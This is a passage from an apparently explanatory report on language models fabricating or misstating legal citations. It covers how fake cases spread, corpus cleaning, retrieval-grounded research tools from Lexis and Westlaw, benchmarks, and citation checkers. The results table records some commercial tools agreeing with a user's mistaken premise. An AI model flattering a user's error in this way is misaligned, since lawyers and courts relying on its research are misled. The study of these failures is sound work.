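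One of the fakes was a 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d," credited to Z. Zhu and five others. Ansari found the same reference in the first version of an earlier preprint on medical imaging, whose authors removed it from later versions. He infers that a language model learned the fake from the preprint and reproduced it for the NeurIPS authors, a process he calls "contamination inheritance." He also asks how many of the other 99 might have a similar origin, which no one can determine from the text of a citation alone.

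The match is suspicious, but training is only one possible explanation. An author could have copied the reference by hand from the preprint, or a chatbot with live search could have found it there. Similar models could also have independently fabricated the same reference for two people. The timing makes training somewhat less likely. The preprint's number dates it to December 2024, and NeurIPS authors submitted their papers in May 2025. Unless an author added the reference in a later revision, a developer would have had to collect the preprint, train a model on it and release the model within about five months.

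The courts that dealt with *Varghese*, *Twigg* and *R v J* did not trace any of them to training text, and could hardly have done so without access to a developer's corpus. ChatGPT produced *Varghese* before anyone had heard of it, so it cannot have been repeating publicity about the fabrication, but the court records don't rule out an older source for parts of the text.

Researchers could look for a legal equivalent without a developer's help. They could turn off search and ask a model about fake cases that courts exposed before its training cutoff. For comparison, they could ask about fakes exposed after the cutoff and new ones they invented. If the model described the older fakes as real more often, or supplied their false holdings without prompting, that would be good evidence that it had learned them from its training data. Researchers could also check whether the original briefs are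 in at least one training corpus, KL3M's, because its documents are public.

### A false alarm about fabricated references

Any search for fabricated citations needs reliable measurements, and one recent audit greatly overstated the problem. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, and he projected how such errors would accumulate from one generation of surveys to the next. After a reader's question prompted him to check his work, he withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The corrected rate was 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval: 0.08% to 0.25%).

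The first audit read the references from PDF files. Extraction often lost the space between a paper's digital identifier and the words after it, so the software looked up the combined text, found nothing and recorded the identifier as invented. It also mistook parts of tables and captions for references. None of the 939 supposed phantoms was a fabrication. Of these, 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files, and 652 led to the work that the author had cited.

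The first audit also missed all 13 actual fabrications. Nine of them were in the 16 papers, out of 50, from which it had extracted no citations at all. Most combined pieces of real publications, for example a genuine topic with invented authors and the wrong conference. Two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a tool that only tested the link would have passed them.

Court filings are prone to the same mistakes, since many are scanned PDFs and their citations contain abbreviations, line breaks and database numbers. An audit that counts every failed lookup as a fabrication could greatly overstate the number of fabricated citations in the legal record. İlter dropped his projections and now treats the copying of fabricated references into later work as an open question. He suggests tracing it through the references' odd combinations of title and author.

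### How copying multiplies inventions

A simple model shows when copying would matter. The numbers here are illustrations and not measurements. Suppose each false citation causes r further ones on average, whether a lawyer copies it, a search summary repeats it or a language model learns it. One invention leads to r copies, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total for each invention, counting the original, is

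1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.1, the total is about 1.11, so 1,000 inventions lead to about 1,111 false citations. If r is 0.8, the total is 5, and they lead to 5,000. If r reaches 1, the sum grows without limit.

Halving the number of new inventions halves the total number of false citations, whatever the value of r. The effect of halving r depends on its starting value. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 removes only about 5% of the false citations, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4 removes two thirds.

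Retrieval grounding reduces the number of newly invented authorities, as does training that rewards a model for answering "I don't know of a case." Warnings in legal databases, published rulings that expose fakes, and removing fakes from training data lower r. Checking citations before filing does both, because it catches errors from the drafter's own chatbot and errors copied from someone else.

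An average r can hide a few dangerous fakes. Suppose nine fakes in ten never spread and the tenth has an r of 0.8. The average r is 0.08, which would give a total of 1.09 false citations per invention. The true average is (9 × 1 + 5)/10, or 1.4, and the one fake that spreads accounts for more than a third of all the false citations. The real record is somewhat similar, in that most fakes appear in a single lawsuit but *Twigg* kept turning up in new documents. That record omits undetected copies, so it may understate r.

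Suppose training contributes 0.05 to r, with the rest coming from other sources. A perfectly clean corpus would then reduce false citations from 1,111 to 1,053 if the total r is 0.1, and from 5,000 to 4,000 if it is 0.8. The reduction is larger when r is high because every copy a model produces can spread further in other ways. Cleaning the corpus therefore prevents the most false citations where people and search engines already often copy them.

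### What cleaning the corpus would cost

The obvious remedy is to check citations before training, and some of the software to do this exists. *VerbCL* (2021) describes how CourtListener's software finds the citations in each opinion, tries to match them to cases and tags them. A developer could run a similar program over briefs and set aside any citations it fails to match.

Real citations vastly outnumber fake ones, so most of the citations the program flags could be real. If İlter's rate of 0.14% applied to a million citations, 1,400 would be fake. If CourtListener failed to verify roughly one real citation in ten, as it did with the older briefs that Liu and her co-authors checked, the program would flag almost 100,000 real citations, about 70 for each fake. A developer could avoid most of these false alarms by flagging only citations to printed reporters, but the program would then miss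 fakes with a Westlaw or Lexis number.

A filter should also separate citations that it looked up and did not find from those that it could not check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested a link-checking tool that could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. When they opened a sample of those unclassified links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked only to software.

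Misattributed holdings are common and need a different filter. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 933 of which include a real authority that does not support the point it was cited for. Demir tested whether inexpensive models could catch such errors by asking them which of several holdings a court had cited a case for, with "none of these" as an option. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

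The most cautious model, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no right answer and rejected all the options in 26% of the questions that had one. A developer who discarded every passage that Jev rejected would lose about a quarter of the sound ones and keep nearly a third of the bad ones. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Jev and three similar models cost less than seven cents per 1,000 questions, or under $7,000 for 100 million. A real filter would cost more because it would have to read the cited opinion, not just choose from a list.

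Excluding flagged opinions would be simpler and would remove little text, since the 889 opinions with a Lexis warning in June 2026 amount to about one for every 7,800 opinions in KL3M. But the flagged opinions are mostly disciplinary rulings, and excluding them would remove much of the text that exposes *Varghese* while leaving in opinions with unnoticed fakes. It would make more sense to keep the rulings and exclude the briefs they condemn.

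If courts or archives put a machine-readable tag around each fake citation, a developer could skip the citation in training and still train on the judge's explanation. During training, software compares the model's prediction for each token with the actual text and adjusts the model accordingly, but a developer can tell it to skip chosen tokens. Slocum and colleagues had it skip a marker at the start of their documents. Tagging citations for software to skip should be more dependable than adding a warning for the model to read.

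However, someone would have to apply the tags, and archives would have to agree on a format and tag old copies. A mistaken tag could also suppress a genuine case. KL3M's software converts court files to plain text or similar formats, which could strip out even correct tags.

Courts could also attach a digital signature to each official decision, so that anyone could confirm that the text came from that court and that nobody had altered it. KL3M already stores a digital fingerprint of every document, but this shows only that the file matches the one KL3M collected. Requiring court signatures would keep a fake opinion like the text of *Varghese* out of training data if someone posted it online as a real decision, but it would not exclude the Georgia divorce order in *Shahid*, because a judge signed it.

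Courts would have to pay for the signing system and maintain it for decades. A developer who accepted only signed judgments would lose all briefs, as well as most older decisions unless courts went back and signed them. Briefs are useful training text because they are full of the "formal argumentation, legal reasoning, and procedural language" that *The Common Pile* identifies as valuable in legal documents. A developer could instead keep every brief from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and admit later ones only if their citations pass a check. False alarms from the check would exclude some recent briefs, but the model could still learn current law from recent opinions.

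## Grounding answers in retrieved case law

Even a model trained on a perfectly clean corpus has to guess about cases that appear rarely or never in that corpus. Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model source text to work from. When a user asks a question, software searches a document collection and passes the results to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Westlaw and Lexis both sell research assistants that work this way, and general chatbots can now do the same. Dahlberg (2026), in *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*, announced a plugin that lets ChatGPT Enterprise search CourtListener's opinions and RECAP's federal court filings.

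Retrieval is much better at reducing invented cases than at stopping a model from misstating real ones. It can also introduce a false authority into an answer if the searched text contains one.

### One question, from search to citation

A creditor who thinks a debt should survive someone's bankruptcy must file a complaint by a deadline in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Suppose the creditor files late and a lawyer asks a research tool whether the deadline is jurisdictional. If it is, the court has no power to hear the complaint. If it isn't, the debtor can lose the objection by failing to raise it in time. In *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional, so the Rule 4007 deadline very probably isn't either. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) recorded a Westlaw tool answering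 that it is.

The tool first needs a search query, which may be the lawyer's own words or a model's rewrite of them. Newer systems, usually called agents, let the model search several times and change the query after reading the results. A query can focus on the wrong issue. The researchers asked a Thomson Reuters tool whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a plane crash. The underlying issue was negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

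The search itself may match keywords, or it may compare meanings. In the second method, a program turns the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how well a query q matches a passage d is

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers in each. A score near 1 means a close match. The formula doesn't account for which court wrote the passage or whether a later court overruled it. Similar wording can also lead to the wrong source. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine," which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Search also can't find a case that isn't in the collection.

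Next, the software ranks the results and keeps only a few. For the bankruptcy question, Westlaw's results included a 1996 bankruptcy court decision. An old decision about the exact rule in the question can easily match it better than *Kontrick*, which concerned a neighbouring rule. A product can use dates, court levels and citator warnings to rank such cases lower, but a warning attached to a whole case doesn't always help. Lexis+ AI once answered an abortion question with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* but has not itself been overturned, so a citator would not have flagged it.

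The model then receives the chosen passages, which are often excerpts rather than whole opinions. If an excerpt comes from the middle of a dissent, or starts just after the words "the defendant argues," it may contain no sign that the court disagreed. Models also misread clear excerpts. The opinion in *Bragg v. Linden Research* reports that the company behind the game Second Life had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool attributed that position to the court.

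The model still writes its answer one token at a time, and its training still affects each prediction. If its training text mostly states a general rule, it may give that rule even when the retrieved passages contain an exception. In the bankruptcy example, Westlaw's tool wrote that a paragraph of the Federal Rules declares the deadlines jurisdictional, but no such paragraph exists. Magesh and colleagues think the claim came from the 1996 decision. If so, the tool presented one bankruptcy judge's outdated view as the text of a national rule.

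If a product lets the model write citations freely, the model can add a case from memory that the search never found. An invented case is much less likely to get through if the software allows only citations to documents it retrieved and links each one. But a link doesn't show that the case supports the sentence. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real Virginia decision that another judge had written.

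An answer can also include a claim with no citation. Westlaw's tool correctly stated a rule about courts of equity, then added an exception without a citation. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri case that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that point.

### The 2024 tests of Lexis and Westlaw

These examples come from the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the test, so that they could not later choose questions to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, 70 had answers that depended on place or date, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing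 that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also put them to GPT-4 without a search tool. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

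The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information. It is misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. For example, a tool might correctly say that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations count as incomplete.

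The lower half of this table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. An answer could have more than one cause.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | Over 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | Over 1 in 6 |
| *Cause:* poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| *Cause:* authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
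| *Cause:* reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| *Cause:* agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The usually quoted range from this study, 17% to 33%, is therefore not a rate of invented cases. All ten Westlaw errors that the paper details involve real authorities, and four state the opposite of what happened in the case. For instance, Westlaw's tool described *Robers v. United States* as holding that a lender's recovery of collateral counts as a return of part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held that it does not.

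Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third row mostly because it answered so little. It searched only guides by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not case law. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with a little under half for each of the other two. Taranukhin and Shwartz make the related point that refusing broadly avoids unsupported claims but withholds information that the law supports.

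All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But when the researchers counted only direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw may have done poorly partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

The causes suggest different fixes. Lexis+ AI more often worked from the wrong documents, so better search would have helped it most. Westlaw's tool often had useful documents but misread them. This division is approximate because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which excerpts reached the model. Newer models have probably reduced misreading more than the other problems, judging by the best scores in Demir and Canbaz's test.

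The tools handled questions with false premises best, a large improvement over older models, which readily explained dissents nobody had written. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases. This matters for preventing invented authorities because people often ask for cases that do not exist.

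### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had quoted Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero." He was talking about AI-Assisted Research, which they had not tested. The criticism was fair, but the researchers were not wholly to blame. They told Lerner, a reporter at Law360 Pulse, that Thomson Reuters had refused them access when they first asked. They tested AI-Assisted Research later that month, and it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

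Dahn then replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it," as Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported. Both his figure and the study's 42% could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rate as an estimate for everyday use. They also note that only the vendors know what customers ask. For the same reason, nobody outside the company can check the 90% figure without seeing the questions and how the company graded the answers. In his own post, Dahn encouraged customers to compare products and wrote that many who had done so chose Westlaw. This is evidence that customers are satisfied, but they would also be satisfied if they didn't notice a misstated holding.

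LexisNexis disputed the study, and its product chief told Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination." But LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the study's finding that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI; Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

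The company also promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations," meaning citations users can click and read. This promise is useful but narrow. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool could keep it by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, even when the case is irrelevant.

### What newer tests measure

All these products and the models inside them have changed since 2024. In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared legal research tools with lawyers who worked without AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) lists the entrants as Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the graders scored each answer on its accuracy, its supporting citations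 and how easy it was to understand.

The AI tools beat the lawyers on accuracy. The specialist products were still better than ChatGPT at citing sources, which Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) took as a sign that access to proprietary data matters. But the three biggest research platforms had no published results, so the test can't show whether the tools most American lawyers know had improved since the Stanford study.

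The best current figures are for general models that Vals AI equips with search tools. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* gives each model a research question that practising lawyers wrote, along with case-law search, web search and up to three hours. The lawyers also wrote a checklist for each question, with about nine required points on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. These are some of the results as of November 5, 2026:

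| Model | Questions passed | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.5% | $23.61 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | $21.61 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |
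| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 20.7% | $1.10 | 4 minutes |

Progress within the year was fast, as the two Gemini models show. But the order at the top means little, because the percentages appear to come from a test of 208 questions, in which case the leader would be only one question ahead of the three models tied for second.

An answer fails if it misses any required point, so a pass rate of 56% also doesn't mean that 44% of the answers contained a false authority. If a question has nine required points and a model gets each one right 94% of the time, independently, it will pass only about 57% of such questions. Vals AI found that models often met most of the requirements and missed one or two. Omitting an exception can ruin a client's case, but it doesn't spread a false authority. These scores therefore can't be compared with the 17% to 33% rate from 2024 or used to measure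 how far that rate has fallen.

A language model also grades the answers, using the lawyers' checklists. Magesh and colleagues had rejected automated grading for their study because deciding whether an authority supports a claim takes close legal reading. A checklist makes grading easier, but because it covers what an answer must include, it may miss an extra, false claim that cites a real case.

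Across all the models, the pass rate was 28.4%. It was about the same, 27.3%, for questions about whether a rule was still good law, but fell to 20.7% for questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents. Every model did worse on these questions than on the rest. A tool that finds both sides of a conflict can still pick the wrong one and support it with a genuine citation.

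Family law had the lowest average, 15.9%, and the best model there passed only 45%. The sample was small, at 22 questions, but the weakness is still worrying because both the *Shahid* order in Georgia and the *Twigg* order in California came from family disputes.

Two other 2026 tests come from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. In March it released a set of American case-law research problems. Toulme (2026), in *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, explains that Harvey and its data partner Snorkel AI selected problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. The set is therefore useful for tracking improvement but not for estimating how often models get a lawyer's ordinary questions wrong. The announcement gives no scores. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe a larger benchmark from May, which has models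 work through a client's files and so does not test case-law research.

Later in the year Harvey tested AI-written briefs, using CourtListener and RECAP records. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside, but she gives no rates. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, whose search tool the models used in part of the test, so both it and Harvey have an interest in how people see the results. Still, the errors she lists make AI drafting look bad, and all of them involve real cases.

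Thomson Reuters tested its own assistant, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that it estimated would take a lawyer six hours each on average. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), written by the company's head of AI reliability, reports that the assistant finished each task in under eight minutes and that experienced lawyers preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. The company's evaluation system separates fabricated authorities from real ones cited for the wrong point, a distinction buyers need, but the article gives no rate for either. Alexander acknowledges that the second kind of error can be more dangerous, because a fabricated case is fairly easy to recognise once someone tries to verify it.

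### When lawyers blame a research tool

Court records rarely settle whether AI products such as Westlaw's and Lexis's invent cases in ordinary use. Pfefferkorn's sample includes a few cases involving these products, but her figures record which tools people had used. A lawyer may have used several, so the figures don't show which tool invented a case.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in Los Angeles, shows how hard it can be to trace false citations to a particular tool. A lawyer for the plaintiff prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini, and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who built a brief on it without checking the citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The special master, retired magistrate judge Michael Wilner, ordered the two firms to pay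 $31,100. He found that AI had produced the errors but did not determine which of the three tools was responsible. Gemini is a general chatbot and could have been the source, so the case doesn't establish whether a Westlaw product invented anything.

A lawyer must check a citation whatever produced it, so judges such as the one in *Hill v. Workday* have good reason not to spend long on the source of a fake one. Their orders are therefore poor evidence about the products involved. Lawyers facing sanctions may also prefer to name a respected research service, because that makes them look more careful than naming a free chatbot would.

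Better evidence can exist, such as the chat log in *Mata*. The three commercial tools in the Stanford study also listed the documents behind each answer. A lawyer who blames such a tool could be asked for the saved question, the answer and that list. If the fake case is in the answer but not on the list, the model probably generated it. If it is on the list, the problem is in the database. If it is in neither, the tool did not supply it.

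The record would also show whether the tool had searched anything. Schwartz's mistake about ChatGPT is easier to make now that the same chatbot can work with or without a connection to case law. A user who has not installed the CourtListener plugin gets equally fluent answers in the same window. Even a tool that always searches may search the open web, as Perplexity does.

### Which errors remain

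Retrieval should reduce non-existent cases and mismatched names more than other errors, provided that the software allows only citations to documents it has found. The way these systems work strongly supports this, but there is little numerical evidence because the public tests do not report a separate rate for invented cases. Retrieval should also improve quotations and page references, since the model can copy from the retrieved text. However, a model can still invent a passage, as the Rule 4007 answer shows.

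Retrieval reduces misattributed holdings less than it reduces invented cases. Having the text of a case helps a model that would otherwise rely on incomplete recall, but the model can still mistake a party's argument for the ruling, miss a later decision or apply a rule to the wrong situation. Because an answer with one of these errors contains a working link to a real case, readers may check it less carefully than an answer from a chatbot they already distrust.

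Retrieval works worst against a false authority that is already in the searched text, and the usual tests barely detect this problem. Computer scientists generally call an answer grounded if it follows the documents that the system supplied, even if those documents are false. By that definition, a tool that found the California trial court's order about the dog and repeated its reliance on *Twigg* would be perfectly grounded. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires support in the law that governs the question, because legal collections are full of outdated and inapplicable material.

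Their examples are the closest evidence on how tools treat bad text. The *Casey* and Rule 4007 answers both presented law no longer in force as current, and both seem to have started with a real opinion describing that law. A real opinion containing a fabricated precedent would look much the same to a search program. Google's summary of Pennsylvania's supposed disclosure rule shows the same behaviour on the open web.

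A developer who wants fewer invented cases will train the model to rely on retrieved passages over its memory, but the more the model does so, the more faithfully it will repeat a false passage. Better models do not remove this trade-off. An agent can partly avoid it by looking up the cases that a retrieved opinion relies on. In *Shahid*, that second search would have failed to find either of the trial court's two authorities, and the agent could have warned the user. But it would have to treat the failed search as a warning, unlike Google's summary of *In re Mears*, which substituted a different case.

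The choice of collection also matters. On Vals AI's benchmark, the models used web search more than any other tool, including case-law search, and *Twigg* began on the web. A research tool with access to RECAP's briefs could search only opinions when a user asks what the law is, and label anything it takes from a brief as one side's argument. That would keep out a fake case unless a judge had adopted it in a signed order.

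## Checking citations with lookups, citators and automated readers

Retrieval prevents invented cases better than misread ones, so a model's draft still needs checking. A lookup can show that a cited case exists, and a citator can show what later courts did with it. But a person or a program has to read the opinion to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### Looking up a citation

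Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, announced a tool that checks citations against CourtListener's database. The database then held nearly ten million citations, and Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now gives the figure as 18,119,492. Users can submit about 50 pages of text at a time. A program called Eyecite finds everything in the form of a volume, reporter and page, corrects variants such as "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644", and looks for a decision with that citation.

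The tool can return one match, several or none, or flag the reporter as unknown. Several matches often come from an ambiguous abbreviation. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, two of which have a case on that page. An unknown reporter, such as "Umbrella" in the documentation's example "33 Umbrella 422," is almost certainly a mistake, because Eyecite's developers compiled their list of reporters by analysing more than 50 million citations.

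A match does not confirm that the cited case exists, because the tool compares citation numbers and not case names. If a brief cites "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338," the tool returns *Cinel v. Connick*, the real case at that page, and the user has to notice that the names differ. The tool also doesn't check statutes or law journals, so it gives no warning about an invented statute.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Sometimes the citation gives a page inside the decision instead of its first page. For example, a search for page 608 in volume 130 of the *Supreme Court Reporter* finds nothing because the decision there, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, begins on page 599. More often the case is unreported and has only a Westlaw or Lexis number. This was the main reason the tool missed about one in ten of the citations that Liu and colleagues took from older appeal briefs.

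One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. An automated checker searched CourtListener for that number and found nothing. A web search then found a federal court document that cited the same case by the same number. Google Scholar had no result, but the checker accepted the citation because of the court document. Inferring that a case exists because another document cites it is fairly safe for a 2006 decision, but with a supposed decision from 2025, the other document might have copied the same fake.

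### What citators miss

The labels that citators give to later treatment of a case are less reliable than many lawyers assume.

In a 2018 study described by Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of decisions, each a case and a later decision that cited it. In every pair, at least one of the citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled the later treatment negative. All three did so in only 53 pairs, or 15%.

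Hellyer then read the opinions to see which labels were right. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite, counting both missed and wrongly described treatment. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the US Supreme Court later overruled, and one citator mislabelled three. Some wrong labels led to further errors in the entries for other decisions, so legal databases were spreading editorial mistakes before chatbots existed.

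Hellyer studied only pairs that a citator had flagged, so these rates don't mean that a third of all Shepard's entries are wrong. The sample leaves out the many neutral citations and any negative treatment that all three services missed. Much of the negative treatment was also mild. A later court often "distinguishes" a case, finding that it doesn't fit the new facts, and missing one such label seldom harms anyone.

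More recent comparisons come from companies with a product to sell. LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, compared 1,000 cases in June 2026 and reports that Shepard's and KeyCite identify reversed or overruled cases at nearly identical rates. Similar rates don't show that the two services flag the same cases, or that either flags cases correctly.

John Rizner, who led the development of a rival citator at the software company Filevine, looked up *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* in Westlaw and Lexis. Westlaw listed 28 reported opinions that treated the case negatively, Lexis listed 13, and he put the overlap at about 41%. That fits 12 shared opinions out of 29. If so, Westlaw had 16 that Lexis lacked, and Lexis had one that Westlaw lacked. In this example, nearly all the risk of missing negative treatment falls on those who have only Lexis, although Rizner presents the overlap as a risk for subscribers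 to either service.

Language models can do some of a citator's work. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, gave four models 239 of Hellyer's pairs, along with the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable label from five broad ones 79.1% of the time. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65%. Gemini identified 21 of the 30 precedents with the most serious label, which covers those that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated. With 16 finer labels, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 67.7%.

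Newer models would probably do better. But the models in this test had an advantage over a working citator, because Demir and Canbaz had already found the relevant paragraphs for them.

Filevine's citator starts from a passage instead of a whole case. A lawyer highlights a sentence in an opinion, and the software follows later citations and searches for opinions with similar reasoning. A language model then describes any conflicts. This can reveal contradictory decisions even when neither cites the other, which a traditional citator can't do. However, Rizner confirmed that a lawyer who checks one passage of a long opinion might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another issue.

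### Testing programs that read the opinion

Liu and her co-authors built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test whether AI systems can find all five types of citation error. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are the model-written holdings from the study by Dahl and colleagues. Of the benchmark's 4,499 citations, 1,107 are false.

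They had each of five models judge 390 of the excerpts, both with and without search. With search, the model worked as an agent that could take up to 30 steps to look up citations, search CourtListener and the web, and read opinions, while keeping a written record of what it had confirmed. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and its own way of organising the work.

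Recall is the share of the errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision, with search | Recall, with search | F1, with search | Precision, no search | Recall, no search | F1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | – | – | – |
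| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 45.9% | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 14.6% | 35.1% | 20.7% |

These figures are from the latest version of the paper. In a version dated May 4, 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a recall of 82.8% and an F1 score of 60.5% for GPT-5.

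Search raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three. One reason is that weaker models treat a failed lookup as proof that a citation is fake. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test excerpts that CourtListener couldn't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. When a citation number returned no match, Claude Code often searched for the opinion's content, which avoids false alarms but leaves the number unchecked.

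Recall also depended on the type of error and how the researchers had planted it:

| Error | How the researchers planted it | GPT-5's recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Random numbers with a reporter that doesn't exist | 100% | 100% |
| Name mismatch | The name or citation of a different real case | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | An earlier page of the same opinion | 52.8% | 18.9% |
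| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | A holding with its meaning changed, or a false one from a model | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores in the first row are less impressive than they look because the planted citations use invented reporters, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, which can be caught with just a list of real reporters. Fabricated citations found in practice tend to be harder to detect. The citation for *Varghese* gave a real volume of the *Federal Reporter*, and a fake with a Westlaw number looks much like a citation to an unreported case. The planted misquotations, by contrast, are subtler than many real ones, since changing "falls within" to "resides within" barely affects the meaning.

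The last row matters most for the spread of false authorities, because lookups and citators can't catch misrepresented holdings. GPT-5 missed about one in six of these, and Claude Code missed about a third, despite its better overall score.

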